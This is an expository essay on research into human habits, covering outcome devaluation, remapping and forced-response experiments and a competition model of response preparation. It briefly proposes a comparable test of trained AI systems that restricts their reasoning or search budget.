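# Exposing Habitual Responding by Restricting Deliberation Time or Inference Compute

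## Habits, goals and the reason for limiting time to think

A slip of action occurs when a person makes a familiar response that no longer serves their purpose. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) opens with the example of someone used to a left-hand-drive car who borrows a right-hand-drive one and may reach for the gear stick with the wrong hand. The driver knows where the gear stick is and would use the left hand given a moment to think, but in a hurry reaches out with the right and hits the door.

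Psychologists use time pressure to expose habits. They train people on a response, change the rule, check that everyone has learned the new rule, and then require an answer within about half a second. People who follow the new rule easily at their own pace often give the old response when rushed. Researchers can test an AI system in a comparable way by limiting the search, written reasoning or network depth it uses before answering. In both cases, the question is whether a gap between hurried and unhurried behaviour reliably indicates a fast, learned policy that ignores a revised objective. A revised objective is a rule, instruction, reward or outcome value that changed after training and that the person or system knows of or can look up.

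### What makes a response a habit

A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, whether or not the response still serves the current goal. Goal-directed control means choosing the action that one works out will best serve the current goal. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, 2021) describes a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. The familiar path across campus triggers his old route. Then he notices and uses goal-directed control to go to another door.

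Neither frequency nor speed is enough to identify a habit, although everyday speech treats habits as things people do often or quickly. A driver may fasten a seatbelt thousands of times, and as Wood points out, the habit can agree with the goal of staying safe without the driver thinking of that goal on each trip. As long as the goal stays the same, an observer can't tell habitual buckling from deliberate buckling. *Two facets of automaticity* reports an experiment that measured how fluent people's movements had become, by execution speed and consistency of timing, and separately measured how much they kept responding for an outcome that had lost its value. People with more fluent movements showed less habitual responding, and a pre-registered follow-up found the same.

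So the usual criterion for a habit is insensitivity to a changed goal. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which the result of a trained response loses its value and the response should stop if it is goal-directed. Adams and Dickinson devised the test for rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then feed it pellets until it is full, or pair the pellets with nausea, and put it back at the lever. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the drop in the food's value can reduce pressing directly only if the rat knows that pressing brings the food and also considers what the food is worth to it now. The experimenters give no pellets during the test, because a rat that received them could learn from them that pressing no longer brings anything it wants.

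Some psychologists reject the distinction. They hold that every human action pursues some goal, and that the professor went to the closed door because a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode his goal of using the new one. Wood objects that nobody could refute this view, because a defender can always propose another goal after an experimenter rules some out. I think the objection is right, but it also limits what people who defend the distinction can claim. They can't show that a response is independent of every conceivable goal, though devaluation tests can show that it persists after a change in the particular goal it served in training.

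### The habits that would not appear

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food, as the everyday idea of habit suggests. If people are similar, more practice should make them more likely to keep responding for an outcome they no longer want.

For years, a single experiment supported the claim that overtraining produces habits in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were sick of it. People trained for three days kept responding for the unwanted snack more than people trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by overtraining, and failed each time.

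Two of the attempts used avoidance tasks. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to cancel electric shocks to their wrists, after either 2 or 33 training trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants they had done so. The group with more training was no more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected side. A version with loud noise instead of shocks had the same result. In the third experiment, each participant learned some pictures over three days and others in one, and then had to stop responding to pictures whose outcomes had become worthless. Performance on the two sets was nearly identical.

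The last two attempts, in New York and Amsterdam, copied Tricomi's snack procedure closely. The three-day groups practised far more than the one-day groups, averaging about 8,600 key presses against 1,900 in New York and 11,400 against 2,100 in Amsterdam. Yet in both cities, the two groups cut their responding for the snack they had just eaten their fill of by similar amounts. A Bayesian comparison favoured the model without any training effect by a factor of nearly four in each city, which is moderate evidence that there was no effect, not just a failure to find one.

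The failures to replicate Tricomi's result extend beyond those two laboratories. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) cites two more, one in a multisite study and the other in a study run inside a brain scanner, as the original was. It also reports a new null result, from an experiment with 107 participants that used money instead of snacks.

There are at least three possible explanations for these failures. People may not form habits of this kind from a few days of key pressing. De Wit and colleagues accept this possibility and cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days on average to form. The teams that ran the two further replications suggested instead that their task creates habits so efficiently that one day of training is enough and two more days add nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt this because it would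 mean that people form rigid habits from hardly any experience. They also support their doubt with data on whether the participants had really stopped wanting the snacks.

The remaining explanation is that people form habits but override them. A devaluation test measures the combined effect of habit and goal-directed control, so someone who stops responding may have no habit, or may have a strong habit and enough control to suppress it. De Wit and colleagues note that someone who persists may likewise have a strong habit or merely weak goal-directed control. They use this to reinterpret earlier work on obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients persisted more than healthy volunteers after longer training. Both groups may have acquired the same habits, with only the patients unable to suppress them. If so, an experimenter who wants to see habits in healthy people has to interfere with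 their control.

### Why time should matter

Restricting time to think is a natural way to expose habits, because habitual control is probably faster than goal-directed control. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, describe a person who means to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work but, rushed and distracted, drives the usual route. On their account, habits link a situation directly to a response. Goal-directed control also requires judging what an outcome is now worth, and a rushed person may act before finishing that judgment.

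Hardwick suggests that a habit could stay hidden because seeing the stimulus may prepare the old response without triggering it. If the person has time, a goal-directed response replaces the prepared one. In the 2019 experiment, people practised for four days and then easily learned a changed rule, but they often gave the old response when they had only about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare.

Milder time pressure seems to have little effect. De Wit and colleagues ended their Amsterdam experiment with a speeded round in which each picture stayed on the screen for 800 milliseconds. Participants pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other, regardless of their training. Watson and colleagues gave people 1.5 seconds to respond after a short training session, and the median participant slipped on 5 of 72 devalued trials. "Time pressure" is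 therefore too loose a description of the method, because the limit has to be short enough to make people respond before the slower process has finished. *Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure*, a preprint, lists only two laboratory tasks in which people behaved more habitually after extensive training than after minimal training, and one of them is the forced-response task that Hardwick used.

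### Stored values and fresh plans

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent learns from reward, has a similar contrast. A model-free agent learns from experience how good each action has tended to be, stores this as a number, and looks it up when choosing. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and uses this to work out the best action when choosing.

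*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, uses the example of the way home from work. With invented numbers, getting home is worth 10 points and a detour past the shop subtracts 4. After months of commuting, a model-free agent has stored a value of 10 for the direct route and 6 for the detour. One afternoon the agent's partner asks for toilet paper, which makes a stop at the shop worth 8 points. A model-based agent changes that one entry in its model, recalculates the value of the detour (10 − 4 + 8 = 14) and goes to the shop. The model-free agent looks up its stored values, which are still 10 and 6, and drives straight home.

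Being told about the errand does not help the model-free agent, because its stored values change only through experience. The standard update moves a stored value Q some fraction η of the way towards what the agent actually received:

Q ← Q + η(reward − Q)

This form applies to a choice that ends the episode. In longer tasks, the estimated value of the next situation is added to the reward. With η at 0.1, the detour's stored value overtakes the direct route's only after seven trips past the shop, and an agent that always picks the highest stored value will not make any of those trips.

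In return, the model-free agent saves computation. A lookup takes almost none, whereas planning takes more the further ahead the agent looks. Planning seems to take more effort for people too. Kool and colleagues describe a task in which a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other one, and there may be treasure where it lands. Suppose a ship flies to the planet it rarely visits and the participant finds treasure there. A model-free chooser takes the same ship again because it led to treasure, whereas a model-based chooser switches to the ship that usually goes to that planet. People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns. In one experiment, participants had to hold two numbers in mind during some trials, and on those trials the model-based pattern almost disappeared.

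De Wit and colleagues give a reason for caution about equating habits with model-free values. Two studies estimated how model-free and how model-based each person was, then gave the same people a devaluation test. Model-based learning predicted who would adjust to the changed value, but model-free learning did not. The model-free agent shows clearly how a stored response can persist after the reward changes, but it may be a poor description of human habits.

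### The same test for a trained network

For an artificial system the contrast need not be a matter of inference, since engineers can often switch the slow part off. A game-playing program may contain a network that proposes a move at once and a search procedure that plays out possible continuations before it commits. A language model can answer immediately or generate written reasoning first. The fast policy is what a trained system does with little or no search or reasoning at the moment of choice. The deliberation budget is the time, search steps, reasoning tokens (the word fragments of the written reasoning) or network computation allowed before a response. If the old response is the one that was correct in training and is wrong under the revised objective, then the budget gap is

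P(old response | small budget) − P(old response | large budget).

If a system gives the old response 60% of the time when it must answer immediately and 5% of the time after long reasoning, its budget gap is 55 percentage points.

A fast policy need not be a habit, however. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews agents that store something between a value and a full model. For each situation, such an agent stores how much it expects to visit every other situation later. This is the successor representation, written M(s, s′). The value of situation s is the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all later situations s′, where R is the current reward. In the drive-home example, the agent has stored that the detour passes the shop. When the shop becomes worth 8 points, the agent updates the detour's value with one multiplication and a sum, and takes the detour without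 planning. It would answer fast, from stored knowledge, and show no budget gap when the reward changed.

A related difficulty with language models is that the new rule is usually in the prompt, so the network processes it before giving even its quickest answer. A game network trained for one fixed reward, by contrast, may have no input for a new reward. Whether a fast policy ignores a revised objective therefore has to be tested case by case.

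### Three conditions for calling it a habit

When a person or system gives an old response under pressure, that is evidence of habit only if training produced the response, the person or system knows the new goal, and the response returns specifically when deliberation is limited.

The condition on training excludes preferences that existed before training. People may favour one key over another, and a language model may favour the more common of two words, for reasons unrelated to the practised task. To separate these preferences from habits, researchers can compare the results with those from people, or a copy of the model, given little or no training on the task.

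It is hard to ensure that participants know the revised objective, as the snack experiments show. In their money version, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the participants who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the "devalued" outcome as more pleasant than the others did. They found a similar but weaker relation between lost liking and changed behaviour when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier replications. Some of the apparently habitual people may simply have wanted the reward. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports a related problem with an older human test, where better questions showed that participants knew about outcomes that could have guided their supposedly habitual responses. Knowledge can also fade during an experiment. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), Rafei, Suddell and colleagues quizzed people on which picture led to which outcome.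 Average accuracy fell from 93% in the first session to 79% just before the final test, and the experimenters had to go over the missed items again. The equivalent check for a planning program is whether its search uses the new reward, because extra search that still maximises the old reward will only confirm the old move.

The condition on deliberation links the error to the lack of time. People make all sorts of mistakes when hurried enough, and a random guess among four keys lands on the old one a quarter of the time. The evidence for a habit is that the old response is more common than the other wrong ones, and that this excess shrinks when the person or system has more time to deliberate. If the old response is just as common with a generous budget, the habit may be too strong to override or the new rule may never have been learned, and comparing budgets does not distinguish these explanations.

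## How a forced-response experiment uncovers a habit in people

In an ordinary reaction-time test, people choose when to answer, so they can wait until they have worked out the right response. In a forced-response test, the experimenter fixes the moment of response and varies when the stimulus appears, which sets the preparation time between the two. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, combined this method with remapping, a test in which a trained stimulus now requires a different response.

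### Practice, a changed rule and a deadline

In the first experiment, 22 people rested four fingers on four keys and learned which key went with each of four letters of the Phoenician alphabet. They practised for four days, with 1,000 trials a day. A correct press brought up the next letter almost immediately, but a mistake set off a buzzer and a one-second delay. After each block of 100 trials, people saw how their time compared with their personal best. Between the first day and the last, their reaction times fell by 81 milliseconds and they made slightly fewer errors.

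On the fifth day, the experimenters swapped the keys for two of the symbols and left the other two alone. For example, if one symbol had gone with the index finger and another with the middle finger, the first now needed the middle finger and the second the index finger. Each swapped symbol therefore had one old response, one new response and two keys that were wrong both before and after the swap. The unchanged symbols showed how quickly people could respond when they had nothing to revise.

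The experimenters then made sure that people knew the new rule. People practised it without time pressure until they had made five correct responses in a row to every symbol.

The same 22 people also did a minimal-practice version with different symbols, some before the four-day version and others after it. In this version, they practised the original mapping only until they reached the five-in-a-row standard, then went straight to the swap. Comparing the two versions was a way to tell a trained habit from a preference for a key or for whichever rule came first.

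When people responded at their own pace, they showed no sign of a habit. They needed an average of 44 trials to learn the new mapping after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice, a difference well within chance. On its own, this result would have been another failure to find a habit, like those de Wit and colleagues had published a year earlier.

In the forced-response test that followed, participants heard four tones, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment during the 1,200 milliseconds before that last tone, so people sometimes had more than a second to prepare and sometimes had almost no time. A message appeared if they pressed more than 100 milliseconds early or late. Wrong answers no longer carried a time penalty, because one would have encouraged people to ignore the tones and wait until they were sure.

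With less than about 300 milliseconds to respond, people guessed, hitting the right key about a quarter of the time even for the unchanged symbols. With more time, their accuracy on those symbols rose steadily and levelled off somewhere between 700 and 900 milliseconds. On the swapped symbols, people who had practised for four days gave the old response more often than chance when they had between about 300 and 600 milliseconds, then less and less often with more time as the new response took over. People who had practised only minimally gave the old response at chance level when they had the least time, and less often as they had more.

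The researchers estimated the shortest preparation time at which people could respond accurately at all. With less time than that, people gave the old response about equally often after minimal practice and after four days of practice. In the first 300 milliseconds beyond that minimum, they gave it 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice (95% confidence interval, 20 to 30). In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points.

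Having longer to prepare removed most of the habit's effect on behaviour, but not all of it. Even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds, people were still more likely to give the old response after four days of practice than after minimal practice. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they summarise the study by writing that the effect of training disappeared with longer preparation.

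The habit appears to come from practicing a particular mapping rather than from a general change in how people approached the task after four days in the laboratory. Half of the people in the minimal-practice condition had already done the four-day version with other symbols, and they showed no habit with the new ones.

Rafei and colleagues list several later studies that replicated the central finding, so it is better supported than the snack experiment's result. However, tests that devalue an outcome under time pressure have given less consistent results. It is less clear how far the finding extends to other kinds of habit. A rat at a lever decides when and how often to press, whereas Hardwick's participants responded to a cue on command. Hardwick and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of habit are related.

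### Preparing a response and starting it

Hardwick's explanation for these results depends on an earlier finding that people wait briefly between preparing a movement and starting it, so their reaction time is longer than the preparation takes. In *Independence of Movement Preparation and Movement Initiation*, Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer (2016) had people reach for one of eight targets. When ten people moved as soon as they could after seeing the target, they started after 212 milliseconds on average. When they had to start on the last of four tones, they could aim accurately with only about 130 milliseconds of preparation. This suggests that when they chose when to start, they waited about 80 milliseconds after they were ready.

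Errors were concentrated in the movements that people started unusually quickly, which suggests that the wait is not a fixed pause beginning when preparation ends. With a fixed pause, people would never start too early, and their errors should be no more common on fast trials than on slow ones. The forced-response data also predicted which participants would make more errors at their own pace, with a correlation of 0.76. In a second experiment, the researchers shortened a deadline in steps to 186 milliseconds. Average reaction times fell to 146 milliseconds and the error rate rose from 3% to 24%, much as the forced-response data predicted.

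So people seem to time the start of a movement separately from its preparation, and can start whether or not they are ready. The forced-response method relies on this, because it treats the key someone presses on the last tone as a sample of whatever they had prepared by then. A participant could spoil the sample by guessing early and pressing late whenever the guess was wrong. To check for this, Haith and colleagues looked at which directions people reached in when they had no time to see the target. People favoured some directions over others, and this bias faded once they could use the target's position. Delaying wrong guesses would not have changed the directions people chose, so the fading gave a second estimate of the preparation time, which differed from the first by 3 milliseconds.

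Hardwick and colleagues rely on the same separation to suggest that a person can prepare an old response and replace it before acting. People who usually give themselves enough time can therefore have a habit for years and rarely show it.

### A model in which one response replaces another

The researchers turned this account into a mathematical model. On each trial, the person prepares the old response at time A after the symbol appears and replaces it with the new response at time B. At the deadline, they give whichever response they have prepared, or guess among the four keys if they have prepared neither. Each time varies across trials according to a bell curve, and B is later on average. The model assumes that the two times are independent, so an unusually early A doesn't make an early or late B more likely.

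There are then two ways to give the old response at time t. Either A has passed and B has not, or neither has passed and the guess happens to land on the old key. Ignoring lapses, this gives

P(old at t) = P(A before t) × P(B after t) + 0.25 × P(A after t) × P(B after t).

As an illustration with invented values, let A have a mean of 400 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 80, and let B have a mean of 555 and a standard deviation of 130. By 450 milliseconds, A has passed on 73.4% of trials, while B is still to come on 79.0%. The first term is 0.734 × 0.790 = 0.58. The second is 0.25 × 0.266 × 0.790 = 0.05. The person therefore gives the old response on about 63% of trials. The same calculation at other preparation times gives these probabilities:

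| Preparation time | Old response | New response | Either of the other two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 300 ms | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 450 ms | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 700 ms | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 900 ms | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The old response becomes more common as more trials reach time A, and less common as more reach time B. Its probability peaks at about 0.64 near 465 milliseconds. The peak is well below 1 because the distributions of A and B overlap, so at that point the new response is ready on some trials and even the old one is not ready on others.

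At 450 milliseconds, the person is hardly more likely to be correct than at 200, but now rarely presses the two keys that were always wrong. The person has recognised the symbol and is answering by the old rule rather than guessing.

A single short deadline could easily miss this habit. At 200 milliseconds the person seems to be guessing, and at 800 milliseconds they give the old response on only 3% of trials. The best deadline also differs between people. Suppose a slower person has the same habit, but both responses take 150 milliseconds longer to become ready. At a deadline of 450 milliseconds, the first person is close to their peak rate of old responses, while the slower person gives the old response on 32% of trials, not far above chance. Experimenters can find each person's peak by spreading preparation times over the whole range.

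Comparing one short preparation time with one long one can also mislead. Preparation time is the deliberation budget here, and in the example the budget gap between 200 and 900 milliseconds is 25 percentage points. If the person had no habit and guessed until the new response was ready, the gap would still be 25 points, because guesses alone hit the old key a quarter of the time. But between 450 and 900 milliseconds, the gap is 63 points with the habit and 20 without it.

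The full model also allows for lapses, in which the new response fails to replace the old one even though there was time. With a 5% lapse rate, the person in the example would give the old response on about 5% of trials at 900 milliseconds, instead of almost none. In the model, these lapses explain why people in the experiment still gave some old responses after a long preparation time.

### Twenty days of practice

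In the second experiment, 14 new participants practised for 20 days over four weeks and completed 20,000 trials. By the end, their reaction times were 75 milliseconds shorter than those of the four-day group at the end of its training. They needed 76 trials to learn the new mapping, compared with about 40 in either condition of the first experiment, largely because they kept giving the old response.

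Although this happened without any time pressure, Hardwick and colleagues think people could have overridden the habit, because the old responses in this block were unusually fast. In 2017, Wong, Goldsmith and colleagues had reported in *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations* that when a task requires a particular reaction time, people carry some of that pace into later tasks. After 20 days of trying to beat their personal best times, participants may have kept answering at the speed that had worked in practice, before the new response was ready. If so, giving people more time does not make a condition unhurried unless they use that time.

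In the forced-response test, the 20-day group gave the old response 10 percentage points more often than the four-day group in the first 300 milliseconds in which accurate responding was possible, but the groups barely differed in the next 300. In *To break a habit, timing's everything*, a commentary published with the study, Courter and Ahmed (2019) take this difference as evidence that practice strengthens a habit. Hardwick and colleagues prefer to explain it by faster preparation. After 20 days, people could prepare the practised response about 48 milliseconds sooner, which leaves a longer period when the old response is ready and the new one is not. In the illustrative example, lowering only the mean of A from 400 to 350 milliseconds raises the peak from 0.64 to 0.73.

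To test this explanation, the researchers took the model they had fitted to the four-day group and changed only the timing of the old response, based on the 20-day group's speed on the unchanged symbols. The adjusted model closely predicted the higher peak, if anything overestimating it.

That is good support, but the new response also seems to have become faster. Its timing was about 48 milliseconds earlier than in the four-day group, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. If both responses speed up equally, the whole curve moves earlier but gets no taller unless their timing also becomes less variable. A somewhat faster new response would also help explain why the predicted peak was a little too high. Faster preparation probably accounts for much of the increase, but an experiment with 14 people can't show exactly how much.

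### Whether a habit can be weak or strong

Hardwick and colleagues compared their habit model with one in which nobody prepares the old response and people guess until the new one is ready. They scored both with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra adjustable parameters. Statisticians usually treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence. On the pooled data, the other model scored better by 217 after minimal practice, but the habit model scored better by 293 after four days of practice and by 330 after 20 days.

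The habit model fitted better for only 1 of the 22 people after minimal practice, but for 17 of the 22 after four days of practice and for all 14 after 20 days. The group curve therefore does not come from just a few very habitual people.

The researchers then tested the comparison on artificial data generated by a known model. It usually identified the right model when the data resembled those of the four-day or 20-day group. When they used the habit model to imitate people with minimal practice, however, the comparison typically favoured the model without a habit, because the two models predicted nearly the same behaviour. A "no habit" result therefore can't rule out an old response that someone prepares only slightly before the new one.

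The habit model treats a habit as all or nothing, so a person who has one prepares the old response on every trial. The researchers also considered a graded version, in which people prepare it on only some trials, and more often if the habit is strong. Tests on artificial data showed that they could not reliably tell the two versions apart from data of this kind, so the successful fits do not establish that a habit is all or nothing.

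The height of the curve does not measure the strength of a habit on its own. In the illustrative example, a person who prepares the old response on every trial, taking 400 milliseconds on average, reaches a peak of 0.64. A person who prepares it on only 80% of trials, but takes 350 milliseconds on average, reaches 0.63. The second peak comes about 35 milliseconds earlier, which would be hard to detect in a few hundred responses that include guesses and lapses. Hardwick and colleagues conclude that they can explain their results without graded habits, but they do not rule them out.

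Courter and Ahmed raise the related question of how people ever lose a habit. Competition over time explains why someone with a second to spare avoids the old response, but not why they would eventually stop preparing it. They propose training people extensively on the new mapping and tracking how the new habit replaces the old one. Such an experiment might also help show whether habits vary in strength, since a graded habit could fade over many sessions, while an all-or-nothing habit would have to stop all at once.

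### Signs of a habit behind a correct answer

If the replacement model is right, people prepare the old response even on trials where they go on to give the correct one. Key presses can't show this directly because they record only the final response. The preprint *Neural dynamics of covert habit activation and control in humans* (2025) reports a search for the old response in brain activity. In a 14-day pre-registered study, the researchers tightly controlled response timing and used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

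The researchers looked at the lateralised readiness potential, a difference in activity between the two sides of the brain that appears when someone prepares to move one hand and not the other. If the old response uses the left hand and the new one the right, a signal of left-hand preparation before a correct right-hand press would suggest that the person had prepared the old response and then replaced it. The researchers report that the potential revealed habits on trials where people overcame them. This supports the model more directly than a good fit to key presses does, because a model without hidden preparation might fit the same presses.

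*Characterizing the Neural Correlates of Habit Expression*, a 2025 conference abstract by Buabang, Suddell and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty people completed both one-day and 14-day training. They made more slips after the longer training, and those whose reaction times had fallen the most had stronger habits. This agrees with Hardwick's view that faster preparation gives the old response more opportunity to appear. In *Two facets of automaticity*, by contrast, people with more fluent movements responded less habitually. That experiment used outcome devaluation, so speed may matter differently in the two tests.

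Another result in the preprint fits the replacement model less well. People with stronger habits needed more frontal midline theta to inhibit them. This brain rhythm, measured over the front of the head, tends to increase when people have to resolve a conflict between responses. The replacement model doesn't include inhibition, because the new response replaces the habit at time B, however strong the habit is.

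Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Martínez-López and colleagues in which people with extensive training needed more time to give the correct new response than people with minimal training. This may also be evidence that the old habit delays the new response, although the extensively trained people may simply have been more cautious. If the habit does cause a delay, A and B are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives only an approximation.

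### The same method with untrained responses

Researchers also use forced responses to study conflicts they did not train into people. In the Simon task, people might press a left or right key according to the colour of a shape, while its position on the screen draws them towards the key on the same side. In the flanker task, they report the direction of a central arrow while the arrows around it point the other way. *The Forced-Response Method* (Lee, Sellers and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as a new way to measure how people process such conflicts.

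In *A Model of the Temporal Dynamics of Automatic and Goal-Directed Processing*, Sellers, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then applied a response preparation model to both tasks. Like Hardwick's model, it separately estimates how long people take to prepare automatic and goal-directed responses. It could account for people's worse performance when the two responses conflict, and describe how people adjust their control from one trial to the next and over longer periods as the share of conflicting trials changes.

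Participants in these tasks have not spent days practising a response that the experimenter then made wrong. A good fit to the model is therefore evidence that a slower response replaces a faster one, but not that the faster one is a habit from training. In Hardwick's experiment, the evidence for a habit comes from the comparison with minimal practice.

The method can also show why people make fewer automatic errors when they expect a reward. They might suppress the automatic response, or they might prepare the correct one sooner. Ordinary reaction-time tests can't easily separate these explanations, because people can avoid errors just by waiting. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (Adkins and Lee, 2021) describes two experiments with fixed response times. Reward made people prepare the correct response faster, but there was little evidence that it further suppressed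 the automatic one.

Haith and colleagues had found that tighter deadlines changed when people started to move but had little or no effect on how fast they prepared. The two results may be compatible, because a conflict task gives people more to work out, while reaching for a visible target takes so little preparation that there may not be much to speed up.

A similar effect in the illustrative example would be easy to mistake for a weaker habit. If B comes 50 milliseconds earlier, the rate of old responses at 450 milliseconds falls from 0.63 to 0.53, even though the person prepares the old response as often and as quickly as before.

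## Choosing how to change the goal and checking that the change is known

An experimenter who wants to detect an old response has to decide what people should do instead. People should give a different response in remapping and usually do nothing in outcome devaluation.

To pass a remapping test, a person has to remember which key now goes with a symbol and prepare that key in time, but doesn't need to think about any outcome. To pass a devaluation test, the person has to remember which outcome a picture leads to and what that outcome is now worth, and then hold back the key press. Someone can fail at any of these steps without having a habit. A person can also pass a devaluation test by accident, because people who are unsure, late or not paying attention often press nothing.

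However, devaluation is closer to the usual definition of a habit, because in a remapping test the person still wants to be correct and only the correct response has changed. Rafei and colleagues therefore asked whether time pressure would also expose habits in a devaluation test, or whether the earlier success depended on remapping.

### One kind of training and two tests

Two groups received the same training in an online game. Participants played a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and getting out into nature. Four coloured buildings stood for organisations where Sam could volunteer, and each led to a picture of either faces or a landscape. For each building, participants learned by trial and error whether Sam should phone or cycle over. A correct choice earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 5. Training consisted of six sessions of 240 trials (1,440 in total), and both groups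 averaged over 96% correct.

In a seventh session, 29 people took a devaluation test. The experimenters told them that Sam was now bored with one of the two outcomes and that they would lose points unless they held back from the two buildings that led to it. The other 28 people took a remapping test, in which two of the organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. This group practised the new rule without time pressure until they got more than 80% of a 24-trial block right.

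Both tests then used the forced-response method, with 360 trials and preparation times between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. A question mark replaced the picture of the outcome so participants could not learn from the results.

Under remapping, people gave fewer old responses when they had more time to prepare. Compared with preparation times of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the rate was 19 percentage points lower at 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, 27 points lower at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds and 28 points lower at 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. Hardwick and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2019.

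Under devaluation, the rate rose slightly instead, by 4, 7 and 6 points over the same intervals. Much of the rise came from two people who did the opposite of what the experimenters had asked. Without them, the increases were 1, 3 and 2 points, and only the 3-point increase was statistically significant.

The difference between the two sets of averages implies that those two people's rate of pressing for the devalued outcome was nearly 50 points higher when they had time than when they were rushed. A habit should produce the most errors under time pressure, so these people behaved more like someone who had misunderstood the instruction and needed time to carry out the wrong plan.

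### What the Habit Index adds

Even with those two people included, the total number of presses for the devalued outcome hardly changed. Combining the estimates from several of Rafei's analyses gives the approximate percentages in this table, next to an index that the researchers calculated for each test:

| Preparation time | Devalued outcome: trained key | Devalued outcome: other key | Valued outcome: either key | Habit Index, devaluation | Habit Index, remapping |
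|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 s | 11% | 6% | 79% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.5–0.8 s | 15% | 0% | 83% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.8–1.1 s | 18% | 1% | 83% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1.1–1.4 s | 17% | 0% | 84% | 0.32 | 0.10 |

People failed to hold back from pressing for the devalued outcome about equally often at all preparation times. At the shortest times, about a third of these presses were on the key that had always been wrong for that building. Once people had time to recognise the building, almost all were on the trained key. Only presses of the trained key count as old responses, so that count rose with preparation time.

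The Habit Index compares these presses with presses for the outcome that kept its value:

Habit Index = 1 − (P[press | valued] − P[press | devalued]).

Someone who always presses for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one scores 0, and someone who presses equally often for both scores 1. For remapping, the researchers replaced the probabilities of pressing for each outcome with the rate of correct responses to unchanged buildings and the rate of old responses to changed ones.

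The comparison is useful because people may press less for everything when rushed, which could hide a habit at short preparation times. People failed to press for even the valued outcome on about 21% of trials with the least preparation time, and on about 16% with the most.

With more time, the index fell by 0.32 to 0.41 under remapping and by 0.03 to 0.06 under devaluation. Rafei and colleagues conclude that habitual responding decreased in both tests, though much less under devaluation.

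That conclusion gives the devaluation test too much credit. Between the shortest and longest preparation times, presses for the valued outcome rose by about 6 points, while presses for the devalued outcome barely changed. The index therefore fell because people pressed more often when they should, but they got no better at holding back. Presses for the devalued outcome were about 22% as common as presses for the valued one at the shortest times and 21% as common at the longest. Under remapping, by contrast, about two-thirds of the fall came from a drop in old responses.

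The remapping result also has a weakness. There were only two keys, instead of Hardwick's four, so every wrong press for a changed building was the old response. When people had the least time, they were correct on 64% of these trials, so they gave the old response on at most 36%, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

People were correct on 89% of trials with unchanged buildings at the same preparation times, so they were not guessing on every trial. But they had practised each unchanged pairing about 360 times, and may have practised each new one only six times before the test. A person without a habit might take longer to recall the new pairing, and guess if they had to respond before then. A minimally trained group would help to distinguish slow recall from a trained habit, but Rafei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have one.

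They also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to a test at random. The groups performed similarly in training, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the tests, but small differences in the results mean little. The experiment is good evidence that remapping under time pressure is the more sensitive test, but weaker evidence about how much of that sensitivity comes from habit.

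### Choosing a response and starting it

Du and Haith (2025) offer an explanation for the difference in *Dissociable habits of response preparation versus response initiation*. According to Rafei and colleagues, Du and Haith trained people for one day, then tested them under time pressure. They found much stronger evidence of habits when people had to switch to another response than when they had to withhold a response.

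Their explanation is that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than starting it. They did find that extensive practice made people worse at withholding a response, but only with associations learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Starting a response may become habitual after years of use but not after a few days of key pressing.

This fits the earlier evidence from Haith and colleagues that preparing a movement and starting it are separate processes. In a remapping test, the person will press a key on the last tone regardless, so a habit only has to affect which key they have ready. In a devaluation test, someone may have the old response fully prepared but not start it, and the experimenter, seeing no press, records a success. A person who passes a withholding test may therefore prepare the same habitual response as a person who fails a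 remapping test.

Du, Forrence and colleagues, in *Action initiation and action inhibition follow the same time course*, compared starting and stopping an action under matched conditions and found the same timing for both, although researchers have often assumed that the two are different kinds of process. This result gives no support to the idea that people hold back faster than they choose a new response, which would leave less time for a slip. It does not settle the matter, since cancelling a movement on a signal is simpler than holding back because of a remembered outcome.

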